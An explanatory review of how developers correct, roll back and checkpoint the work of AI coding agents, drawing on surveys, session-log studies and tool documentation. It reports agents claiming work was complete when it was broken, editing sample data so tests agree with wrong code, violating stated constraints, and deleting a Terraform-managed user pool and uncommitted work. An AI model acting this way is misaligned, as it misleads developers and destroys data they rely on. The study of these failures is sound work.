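# Correcting and reverting the work of AI coding agents: when feedback improves the software and when it fails

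## What it means to supervise a coding agent by correction

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading and editing files and running commands in a loop. Well-known examples are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent takes many small steps before it returns the changed code. Agent use has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026.

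Supervising a coding agent by correction means letting it act and fixing its mistakes afterwards, rather than approving each step in advance. The supervisor tells the agent what is wrong, restores an earlier state, or feeds back test results and other error reports. The supervisor is usually a developer, although a program that runs tests and returns the failures can do part of the job. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users, and 57% said that they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The sample is not representative of developers at large, but the results suggest that most correction concerns ordinary misunderstandings.

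### One bug fix, step by step

In an invented example, a shop's billing program ignores refunds when it calculates what a customer owes, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The harness, the program that gives the model tools and runs its commands, adds the instruction to the model's context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next action. The model requests a search of the project for the word "balance", and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then sends requests to open a file, change a line in it and run the tests. One test fails, the harness adds the error message to the context, and the model makes another edit. The tests pass, and the agent reports that the work is done.

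Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, describes the same cycle, in which the agent evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives results and repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says these phases blend together. When the agent stops, it is the person's turn. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent adds a "like" button, runs the tests and hands the result back for the user to check.

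Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write the loop as three equations:

- u_t ~ π(c_t)
- (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, u_t)
- c_{t+1} = U(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})

At step t, the model π makes a decision u_t based on the context c_t. The decision changes the environment (mainly the files) from state s_t to s_{t+1} and produces an observation o_{t+1}, such as a test result. The rule U then adds the decision and the observation to the context. The full record of these steps is the agent's trajectory.

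In the equations, a bad decision u_t enters both the next state of the files and the next context, which makes errors awkward to remove. Suppose the billing agent assumes that the program stores refunds as negative numbers, when it actually stores them as positive numbers with a label. The agent writes a wrong line of code and edits a file of sample data so that the tests agree with it. The context now also contains the agent's statement that refunds are negative. If a developer restores only the files, that statement remains, and the next attempt may well repeat the mistake. Clearing only the conversation leaves the altered sample data, which a fresh agent will read as evidence that refunds are negative.

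Zhuang and colleagues measured the effects of restoring an agent's files and its context. Their tool lets an agent return to an earlier point in its own run, and they tested it with the model GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. The agent solved 62.2% of the tasks with no way to go back, 65.9% when the tool restored only the files, and 43.9% when it restored only the context. It solved 87.8% when the tool restored both and carried over a note about the failed attempt. Restoring the context while leaving the changes on disk was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the agent's context no longer matched the files. The tool's developers also built the benchmark, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, so the gaps may be smaller in routine work.

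### Forward repair, rollback and restart

A supervisor who knows about an error can respond in three ways. Forward repair fixes the error with further edits from the current state, which keeps all the good work but also any traces the error has left. Restart begins the task again from the initial state, which discards the good work along with those traces. Rollback restores a checkpoint, meaning a saved state of the files and sometimes of the conversation and databases, and discards what the agent did after it. Rollback can remove the traces and keep the good work, but only if a checkpoint exists at the right point and someone can identify it.

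One of Zhuang and colleagues' cases compares forward repair, restarting and rollback. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical image files, then build a catalogue of images that included six deliberately malformed test files, which it had to leave unchanged. In the forward-repair run, the agent fixed the library but started the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals, and the run met nine of ten requirements. Each restart brought back the original files but discarded the library repairs, and after 26 restarts the last attempt met eight requirements. With rollback, the agent returned to the point just before it had built the catalogue, kept the repaired library, used the right setting and met all ten. The developers of a rollback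 tool picked this case, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often each response is best.

Still, 37% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Rollback also has a recovery boundary, which separates the state it restores from the state it leaves changed. The tool in *AgentRewind*, for example, restores the project's directory but cannot undo a network request.

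### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Someone or something must find the error before any of these three responses is possible. External feedback is information about an error from outside the model, such as a failed test, a compiler message or a developer's comment that "the balance should be zero after a full refund, and it is 40." In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own output without any such information, as when a developer tells it only to "check your work."

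Correction has parts that can fail separately. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits it into detecting that an error exists, locating it and producing a corrected solution. In the billing example, detecting the error means seeing that the balance is wrong, locating it means tracing it to the assumption about negative numbers, and correcting it means changing both the code and the sample data.

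Li tested three older models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 detected 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45 when Li asked it to verify its work. Claude 3 Haiku detected only 15 of 148 but corrected 43, apparently by solving the problems afresh, so detecting an error and repairing it were largely separate abilities. When Li gave these two models their own guesses about where the error lay, their correction rates fell by about half, to 15.5% and 12.8%. The third model, DeepSeek, went from 5 to 8 corrections out of 30, although Li writes that hints hurt every model. These results are only indirect evidence about coding agents. Li also gave the models only wrong solutions to correct, so the rates don't account for any right answers they would have changed to wrong ones.

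People also fail to correct errors at each step from checking the code to repairing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed short Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defective code that still passed the checks provided. In 65 of 71 such cases, participants did some checking of their own. In 40 they examined a risk that the task actually posed, and in 35 their check produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and repaired it in 26. They repaired two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 of 71, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experimenters had planted the defects, and the share that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general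 rate for developers.

What counts as an error depends on the quality being judged. Software has passing behaviour if it does what its tests and requirements specify. It is secure if it does not expose data or let an attacker in, and maintainable if the next developer can understand the code and change it safely. A refund fix could pass every test while writing card numbers to a log file and copying the refund rule into three places. If the tests were the only oracle, meaning the only way of deciding whether the software is right, that fix would be accepted.

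Developers report trouble of all three kinds. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said agents often reported work as complete when parts were missing or broken. About 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, such as passwords or keys written into generated code, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. These are developers' impressions, not measurements of code, but a supervisor who corrects only failing tests would leave many of these problems uncorrected.

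### Approving each action beforehand

The main alternative to correction is to check an agent's actions before they run. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) argues that feedback may arrive only after a harmful action has run, when diagnosis can no longer prevent it. The paper's system judges each proposed action and then allows it, redirects it or pauses the agent.

In practice, developers mix the two approaches. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. They found that developers set limits before the first prompt, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

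Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers with no project of their own at stake may approve commands more readily than developers do. Still, in the independent survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review, and those who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less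 likely to do so.

Automated approval can also stop useful work. Zhuang and colleagues added a small monitoring model that could block any action before it ran. GPT-5.4's success rate dropped from 62.2% to 34.1%, while the weaker GPT-5.4 mini barely changed, at 36.2% against 33.7%. These results come from one monitor, which also blocked an action whenever its own reply was unreadable.

### What correction costs

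A simple account shows when correction is the better choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that a task contains an error, d the chance that the supervisor notices it in time, r the cost of recovery and L the loss if the supervisor misses it. The expected cost of errors per task is then

p[d·r + (1 − d)·L].

Suppose the agent makes an error in 20% of tasks (p = 0.2), a noticed error takes 10 minutes to fix (r), and a missed one takes 120 minutes (L). If the supervisor notices 80% of errors, correction takes an average of 0.2 × (8 + 24) = 6.4 minutes per task. If the supervisor notices half of them, it takes 0.2 × (5 + 60) = 13 minutes. Approving every action would be slower than correction in the first case but faster in the second, assuming approval takes 10 minutes per task and catches every error. The two strategies take the same time when the share of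 errors noticed, d, is about 0.64. At d = 0.4, close to the share of defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved, correction takes 15.2 minutes.

The assumption that approval catches every error is optimistic. If it catches only a share a of errors, and the supervisor corrects the rest afterwards with d at 0.5, the total is 10 + 13(1 − a) minutes. That beats correction alone only when a is above 0.77, far higher than the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. Reflexive clicking takes less than 10 minutes, but it catches correspondingly few errors.

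Changing one quantity at a time, starting from the first case, shows how easily correction loses its advantage over a perfect approval that costs 10 minutes:

| Situation | Cost of correction per task |
|---|---|
| First case: p = 0.2, d = 0.8, r = 10, L = 120 | 6.4 minutes |
| The supervisor notices only half of the errors | 13.0 minutes |
| Recovery takes an hour, for want of a usable checkpoint | 14.4 minutes |
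| One correction in five fails, and the full loss follows | 10.2 minutes |
| A missed error costs eight hours | 20.8 minutes |

The last row shows why human approval is still useful where mistakes can do serious damage. Anthropic makes automated review the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The three rows above it correspond to three conditions for supervising by correction. The supervisor must notice the error before other work builds on it or its effects leave the machine. The supervisor must also be able to restore the earlier state without making recovery a separate project. Finally, the agent must act on the correction, repair the fault without breaking something else, and not repeat the error a few steps later. All three conditions must hold, so their success rates multiply: a supervisor who notices 80% of errors,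 and whose corrections succeed 80% of the time, fixes only 64% of errors.

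## What goes wrong in real sessions and who puts it right

Logs of real sessions give some evidence of how often developers notice an agent's errors and how agents respond to correction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions and compared the code that agents wrote with the code that developers committed (saved to the project's permanent history). The two studies overlap, because 5,785 of the sessions in the first come from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data.

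### Extracting episodes from the logs

Tang and colleagues' sessions come from 1,639 public projects. About 12,200 took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where the developer and the agent work on the same open files, and the other 8,300 or so on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. Most of the logs were chat histories that developers had published with their code, and the most recent are from April 2026.

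The researchers looked for breakdowns that became visible because the developer pushed back. In a breakdown, the agent failed to do what the developer had explicitly asked or evidently meant. The researchers call each breakdown an episode.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction. For each suspected episode, it wrote a description and quoted the log as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported the description, and rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 candidates. About 39% of the rejected candidates criticised something the agent did that the developer had not criticised. Another 36% said the agent had failed to take an action that may have happened outside the saved chat.

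That left 16,118 episodes. Two reviewers checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine. They also searched 30 sessions for episodes the model had missed and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2.

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by what went wrong, why, what damage followed and who resolved it. On a sample of episodes that two researchers had labelled by hand, the model matched their agreed answer 84% of the time for what went wrong and 96% for whether the log showed a resolution, but only 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The two researchers had agreed on severity in only 71% of cases, so the model's low score there partly reflects how hard severity is to judge.

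### Seven kinds of breakdown

The table shows the share of episodes with each of the seven symptoms that Tang and colleagues identified. About 30% of episodes have more than one symptom, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
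| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The constraints that agents violated were often mundane. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them. One developer asked for a minimal database change, to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of these violations to a plain failure to follow instructions, a residual category for cases where the instruction was clear and nothing in the log explained why the agent had not followed it.

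In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intentions, the request had left an important question open. For example, one developer asked whether a web page could have pagination. The agent built a list that loads more items as the visitor scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

When agents reported their work inaccurately, they usually claimed success prematurely. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer replied with a database error about a missing column.

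The less common symptoms can be hard to tell apart. An agent extending a set of tests wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the program correctly returned 1936, which counted as faulty code. Another agent received a list of build errors in named files and replied that those files did not exist in the project. It had misdiagnosed the fault as outdated settings, and the next build printed the same file names. In a third case, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent changed the proportions of the whole presentation. The developer had wanted an explanation, and also wanted every slide in landscape.

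These proportions limit what automatic feedback can do. A test can expose faulty code and some false claims of success, but it usually won't reveal that the agent ignored a request to keep a change small or built the wrong kind of page navigation. For the two most common symptoms, often only the developer can recognise the error.

Skill at coding may not help agents follow constraints much either. Constraint violations and faulty code occurred in the same session about 0.7 times as often as they would if they were unrelated, which suggests that they are separate problems.

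### Damage, and who repaired it

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

In 76% of cases where there was damage, it affected the code the agent was working on. But of the eleven hard-to-reverse episodes, five affected something outside the project, such as a live service, and four affected the wider project. In one of these episodes, the agent rewrote the project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

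The severity figures are the least reliable in the study, given how often the model's ratings differed from the researchers'. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, the split between wasted effort and minor damage changed. Hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% in both analyses, but its exact rate is uncertain. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low figure as evidence that agents are safe without supervision, because developers were watching and stepped in before many errors could spread.

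The log showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. The other episodes did not necessarily go unresolved. Developers tend to report failures and to move on without comment when something works. The resolved episodes divide as follows:

| Who resolved it | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after pushback | 1,376 | 91.49% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 5.52% |
| The agent, unprompted | 45 | 2.99% |

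Agents did better with malformed commands, correcting about 20% of the resolved cases unprompted. Such commands usually produce an error message at once. In one case, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows command line does not accept. The command failed immediately, but the developer still had to pass on the error. Developers took over most often when the agent had gone beyond the request, in 13% of resolved cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing which changes to remove.

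### A session in which the error came back

One of the eleven severe episodes shows how a correction can fail. A developer wanted to let an application's users log in without a password. Their accounts were stored in a user pool in Amazon's Cognito service, and the project managed that pool with Terraform. Terraform changes cloud services to match a written description, and it makes some changes by deleting a service and creating a new one.

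The agent edited the description of the user pool. Applying the change deleted the old pool and existing users' data. In message 21, the developer, swearing heavily, told the agent that changing the user pool was the wrong solution and had destroyed user data.

The agent then edited the user pool again. This time an error message showed that the change would delete the pool, and in message 23 the developer pointed out that the agent had been about to repeat its mistake. The agent agreed and said it needed to stop touching the pool's configuration entirely. The developer reverted the code, had to recover the lost state by hand, and allowed the agent only to plan the recovery.

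The first pushback was specific about the damage and the part of the system involved, but the agent still tried to add passwordless login by editing the pool. It did not state the rule it needed until after the second attempt. The error message prevented a second deletion, but reverting the code could not restore the accounts deleted the first time.

The episode also shows how loose the labels can be. GPT-5.4 classed it as a violated constraint, a label meant for instructions the developer had stated outright. But in its description, GPT-5.4 wrote that the agent should have inferred the constraint from the loss of data. Some of the 38.33% may therefore be failures to infer a constraint rather than disobedience.

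A session in Baumann and colleagues' collection followed the same pattern with lower stakes. The agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections, and never checked its assumption about which setting controlled the effect. A judging model scored the session 10 out of 100 for success.

### Why 2.99% is not a rate of self-correction

Tang and colleagues' data include an episode only if the developer pushed back, so their figures can't show that agents catch about 3% of their own errors. When an agent notices a failed test and fixes its code before handing over the result, the study doesn't count the fix.

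An analysis based on pushback can greatly understate how often an agent corrects itself. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a week and fixes 60 of them before its turn ends. Of the other 40, the developer overlooks 15, fixes 5 by hand and objects to 20, which the agent then repairs. The agent caught 60% of its own errors, but the analysis would include only the 20 that drew an objection and would put the self-correction rate at zero. The real data do contain a few unprompted corrections, 45 in all, in which the agent fixed the problem on a later turn without an explicit objection. Measuring self-correction requires complete trajectories, including errors that no developer saw.

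The 91.49% figure is the share of visible resolutions that followed pushback. It doesn't measure how often pushback leads to a resolution. If a developer objects ten times and the agent fixes the problem once, only the success counts among the resolved episodes. The Terraform session, for instance, isn't counted because its resolution is unknown.

The missing cases also distort the comparison between symptoms. Tang and colleagues note that developers who see a small coding error in an editor may simply fix it, but they tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. The true share of faulty code is therefore probably higher than 17.82%.

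### Editor, command line and change over time

Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 in editors. A larger share of the command-line episodes were violated constraints, as the table of symptoms shows, and a smaller share were faulty code. When a command-line episode caused damage, the damage reached the wider project in 31% of cases and external services in 8%, compared with 13% and 2% in editors. Command-line agents often deploy programs and manage a project's history as well as edit files, so their errors can affect more than the code.

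The two settings also differ in which agents people use and which tasks they assign, so the interface may not cause these differences. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the larger of their two sources, they found differences in the same direction, but smaller. In that source, violated constraints made up 45% of command-line episodes and faulty code made up 12%.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell by about 0.1 a year. Part of this decline may come from the growth of command-line use, where there are fewer episodes per message. Violated constraints and inaccurate reports grew as a share of episodes, though both may still have become less frequent in absolute terms. The growth in the share of violated constraints was statistically significant in editors and on the command line separately. The growth in the share of inaccurate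 reports was not significant in either, so a shift towards the command line could account for some of it.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards writing code that passes tests more readily than following a developer's constraints or reporting honestly. That would explain why coding errors shrank as a share of the total, but the study did not test this explanation.

A session was also more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same project had contained one (a probability of 0.519, compared with 0.336 if it had not). Each symptom was more likely than chance would predict to recur in the next troubled session. This was especially true of malformed commands, which were about four times as likely as usual to appear if they had appeared in the last one. An agent that uses the wrong command syntax for a developer's machine will probably do so again in a new conversation,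 unless someone has recorded the correction where the agent will read it.

The carry-over could come from a persistent error, but it could also arise because two sessions in a row often involve the same developer and the same difficult piece of work. A developer who complains readily will produce episodes in both sessions, even if the agent makes no more errors than it does elsewhere.

### How often developers push back

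Baumann and colleagues obtained their sessions through Entire, a tool that records an agent's work and stores the record with the resulting commit. Developers on public projects chose to share these records. By September 2026 the collection covered more than 700 projects and 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and 16% of the sessions came from the project that develops Entire itself.

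In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Interruptions were especially common when an agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out. That step made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. At that point, the user could still redirect the work without undoing any code.

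Baumann and colleagues report a pushback rate of 45.7%, counting messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report that something does not work. Corrections include changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so the rate doesn't mean that the agent was wrong nearly half the time. Tang and colleagues, whose command-line data came largely from the earlier SWE-chat release, found only 0.051 episodes per message. They counted an episode once however many times the developer objected, and only if it had held up the work. These definitions explain at least part of the ninefold gap between the two figures.

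The labels are also too uncertain to justify the decimal place. Baumann and colleagues classified the messages with a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, because a better one would have cost much more. On 100 messages labelled by people, the model was right about whether there was pushback 79% of the time. Two people working independently had agreed 94% of the time.

Pushback also depends on how easily a user can see an error. The visual design of user interfaces was one of the two topics with the highest pushback rate, 74%. Agents may be worse at this work, but a misplaced button is also much easier to notice than a subtle fault in a calculation.

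AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, counts an agent's answer as accepted if the user's next message contains no pushback. But users may also raise no objection because they missed the problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants were mostly confident in code whose defects they had left unresolved, so a log of their sessions would have shown few complaints. According to the Stanford entry, the data are observational and only one system answered each prompt, so a difference between two agents' acceptance rates may be due to the different requests they received.

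Some failed sessions are missing from the data because sessions are not shared when the user abandons the agent's work without committing anything. A judging model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Nobody knows what share of all sessions are abandoned this way, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 20%, and those sessions scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

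### Why more surviving code may not mean better code

Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' work developers kept by replaying every agent edit and comparing the result with the commit, line by line. Of all the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived. People left out or deleted 29.8%, and the agent rewrote or a person edited the remaining 11% or so.

Not all of the lost code was wasted. When agents rewrote their own lines, it was usually because a user had pushed back, so some of the loss is ordinary correction. The method also counts a line as lost if a developer moved it to another file or reworded it. The analysis covers only the 48.6% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to a commit, so it leaves out abandoned sessions, which would lower the survival rate.

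Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which made up 41.1% of all sessions. In these, 65.0% of the agent's code survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed.

This may be because developers hand over the whole job when it suits the agent, so the code is better and there is less to remove, or it may be because they examine the code less. Suppose two developers each receive the same 100 lines, 20 of which are faulty. The first reads them, deletes the faulty ones and commits 80. The second runs the program, sees that it starts and commits all 100. Survival is 80% for the first developer and 100% for the second, although the agent wrote the same code for both.

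The category definitions add to the problem, because a session no longer counts as vibe coding once the developer rewrites a few per cent of the agent's lines by hand. Careful editing therefore moves sessions into the group with lower survival. This can explain only part of the gap, because people discarded far more lines than they rewrote.

Users pushed back at about the same rate whether or not the agent wrote all the code, so those who left the writing to the agent were not passive. But they may have been responding to what the program did on screen, since a user can complain many times about a page's behaviour without opening the code.

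Vibe coding cost more per committed line, even though a larger share of the agent's code survived. The median was $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when people and agents shared the writing. The kinds of task may differ, so this does not prove that sharing the writing would save money.

### Vulnerabilities per committed line

Security is one measure of whether the surviving code was better. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new warnings in the files each commit changed.

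| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced warnings at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits written by both. The rate for joint commits was therefore only slightly above that for people alone. This is consistent with less scrutiny explaining some of the higher survival, but it could also mean that people leave everything to the agent in projects where security matters less to them.

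A warning does not confirm a vulnerability. Two patterns produced 46% of the warnings. The most common, at 33%, occurs when an automated build script refers to outside code by a label that can later point to different code. An agent that often sets up new projects would trigger this warning more than a person who maintains an old one.

The number of lines may also distort the comparison. The rate across all commits was 0.13, almost the same as for people alone. If that figure pools all the added lines, agents' commits can account for only a small part of them, despite making up 41% of sessions. The human commits must then be very large, perhaps because some contain imported or generated files. Such files would add many lines but few warnings, making the rate for people look lower than it is for code they typed themselves.

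The estimates also changed considerably as the collection grew. In the April version of the paper, *SWE-chat* (2026), the vulnerability rate for vibe coding was about nine times the human rate and five times the shared one. That version also reported that users pushed back in 39% of turns and that less than half of the agents' code survived. Other papers, including Tang and colleagues', still quote figures from that release. Vibe coding has the higher vulnerability rate in both versions, but its ratio to the human rate fell from about nine to 3.8 within five months, so the ratio is not a stable estimate of how much riskier agent-written code is.

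## Preparing a state to return to, and what rollback leaves changed

The developer in the Terraform session reverted the code, but this did not restore the deleted user accounts. Such damage is rare in session logs, but later edits to the code cannot repair it. Whether a supervisor can undo an agent's mistake depends on what someone saved before the agent acted and whether the agent could reach the saved copy.

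Organisations that use agents often have to undo the agents' work. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures.

### Commits and worktrees

Most software projects use Git, a program that records versions of a project's files as commits. Suppose the developer of the billing program makes a commit before asking the agent to fix refunds, and the agent then changes four files and creates a fifth. The command `git restore` can copy the four files back from the commit, but the developer has to delete the fifth separately because Git has no record of it.

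If the agent has already committed its work, `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses the changes and keeps both versions in the history. `git reset --hard` moves the project back to an earlier commit and discards all uncommitted edits to the files Git tracks, including any the developer made by hand.

OpenAI recommends making a Git checkpoint before and after each Codex task. Vaughan (2026), in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, suggests setting uncommitted work aside with `git stash` before a run. This removes the developer's unfinished edits from the project folder, so the agent starts from the last commit and cannot see or overwrite them. If the task builds on those edits, committing them is better.

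Vaughan also explains why the usual Git habits work less well with agents. One agent turn can change files anywhere in the project and mix useful changes with harmful ones, so a single commit at the end of a long run may contain both. The developer then has to separate them by hand or lose the useful changes when reverting the commit.

Git also skips files on the project's ignore list, typically local settings, passwords and compiled programs. If an agent overwrites an ignored settings file, reverting to an earlier commit won't restore the old version.

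A worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's files altogether. It is a second copy of the project's files that shares the original's Git history. OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes how the Codex app uses one:

1. The developer picks a starting branch, which is a named line of commits.
2. Codex creates the worktree from the latest commit on that branch and copies over any uncommitted changes.
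3. The agent edits and tests inside the worktree while the developer's own copy stays as it was.
4. The developer keeps the result by turning it into a branch or moving it to the main copy, or abandons it.

The user can then go back by abandoning the worktree. The app keeps the 15 most recent worktrees by default and saves a snapshot of any worktree before deleting it.

A worktree isolates only files. If the settings in both copies point to the same test database, an agent in the worktree can still change the data the developer is using. The copies also share one Git history, so deleting a branch in one deletes it for both.

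### Hidden snapshots

Developers forget to commit, and frequent automatic commits would clutter a project's history. Some harnesses therefore save versions of the files where the developer does not normally see them.

Codex used to do this inside the project's own Git repository. According to OpenAI's *feat: git tooling for undo*, the change that introduced the method, the harness collected the current files, including any ignored files it had been set to include. It then ran `git commit-tree`, which writes a commit without attaching it to a branch or tag, so the commit never appeared in the project's history. The harness kept the commit's identifier, and to undo the agent's work it ran `git restore` with that identifier as the source. Untracked and ignored files that weren't in the commit stayed as they were.

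OpenAI (2026) removed these snapshots on 27 April and replaced the undo function with a notice that it is unavailable. Older instructions that rely on undo no longer work, which is one reason to check a tool's current documentation before a long run.

The coding agent Cline uses a separate, hidden Git repository instead. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the tool commits the project's files there after every edit or command. If the agent edits three files in sequence, the developer gets three checkpoints and can restore any of them. The hidden repository includes files that the project's own Git does not track. In very large projects, the constant copying takes up storage and slows the agent, and Cline suggests turning checkpoints off if that happens.

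A checkpoint in Google's Gemini CLI contains the conversation, the action the agent was about to take, and a hidden Git snapshot of the files. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that restoring a checkpoint brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the action again, so the user can run, change or skip it. The feature is off by default.

Some hidden snapshots also have size limits. *Safe to Resume?* describes Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves a checkpoint of the project before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and leaves out any file larger than 10 MB. If a small shop kept its whole database in one 50 MB file in the project folder, Hermes would not save it.

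### Checkpoints tied to each prompt

Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro create a checkpoint at each user prompt. Anthropic says Claude Code captures the state of the code before each prompt and tracks every change the agent makes with its file-editing tools. To go back, the user picks an earlier prompt from a menu and chooses whether to restore the code, the conversation or both.

Checkpoints saved at each prompt are convenient because users remember what they asked for. But users can't use them to return to a point in the middle of the agent's work. If one prompt leads to 40 edits and the 36th is wrong, restoring the checkpoint also discards the 35 good edits before it.

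Claude Code also does not track files that the agent changes through shell commands. The menu will restore a file that the agent rewrote with its editing tool, but if the agent deleted the file with `rm`, the menu may have nothing to restore it from. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

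Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind* describes a similar mechanism, except that restoring a checkpoint always rewinds the conversation too, so the model's context matches the files. A separate function starts a new conversation from an earlier turn without changing the files.

Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's machine, separately from Git, and they track only the agent's changes. In April 2026, a staff member confirmed in the forum thread *Cursor 3* that the new version still creates a checkpoint at each prompt that changes code. But sessions that run in the cloud or in the background have no restore button, according to a reply in the thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

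Some products split rollback between two programs. OpenAI's *feat(app-server): thread/rollback API* adds a function that drops the last few turns from a Codex agent's context, but the code editor connected to Codex has to restore the files. If only one step succeeds, the agent's context no longer matches the files. A developer who deliberately restores only the files should tell the agent which edits were undone.

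### Snapshots of the whole environment

A broader checkpoint covers the environment in which the software runs. E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated cloud machines where agents can work. According to *Safe to Resume?*, E2B briefly pauses a sandbox and copies its files and memory, including running programs. A developer can later start a new sandbox from the copy. A test server and a local database inside the sandbox would come back in the state they were in when E2B made the copy.

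Replit, which hosts both the agent and the finished application, saves project files, installed packages, settings, the conversation and the contents of the database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says users "never have to worry about losing" their work, but it also says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects the option to restore it. Even then, only the development database is restored. The production database, which holds real users' data, has its own restore procedure.

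Keeping the production database separate from the rollback preserves data written after the checkpoint. Suppose a shop saves a checkpoint at 10:00, an agent breaks the payment page at 10:30, and the developer rolls back at 11:00. If the rollback included the production database, it would erase every order that customers placed in that hour.

Leaving the database out of a rollback can also break the software. If the agent renamed a column from "refund" to "credit" and changed the code to match, rolling back the files restores code that uses the "refund" column, which no longer exists. The developer then has to restore the old column name without losing orders added since the rename.

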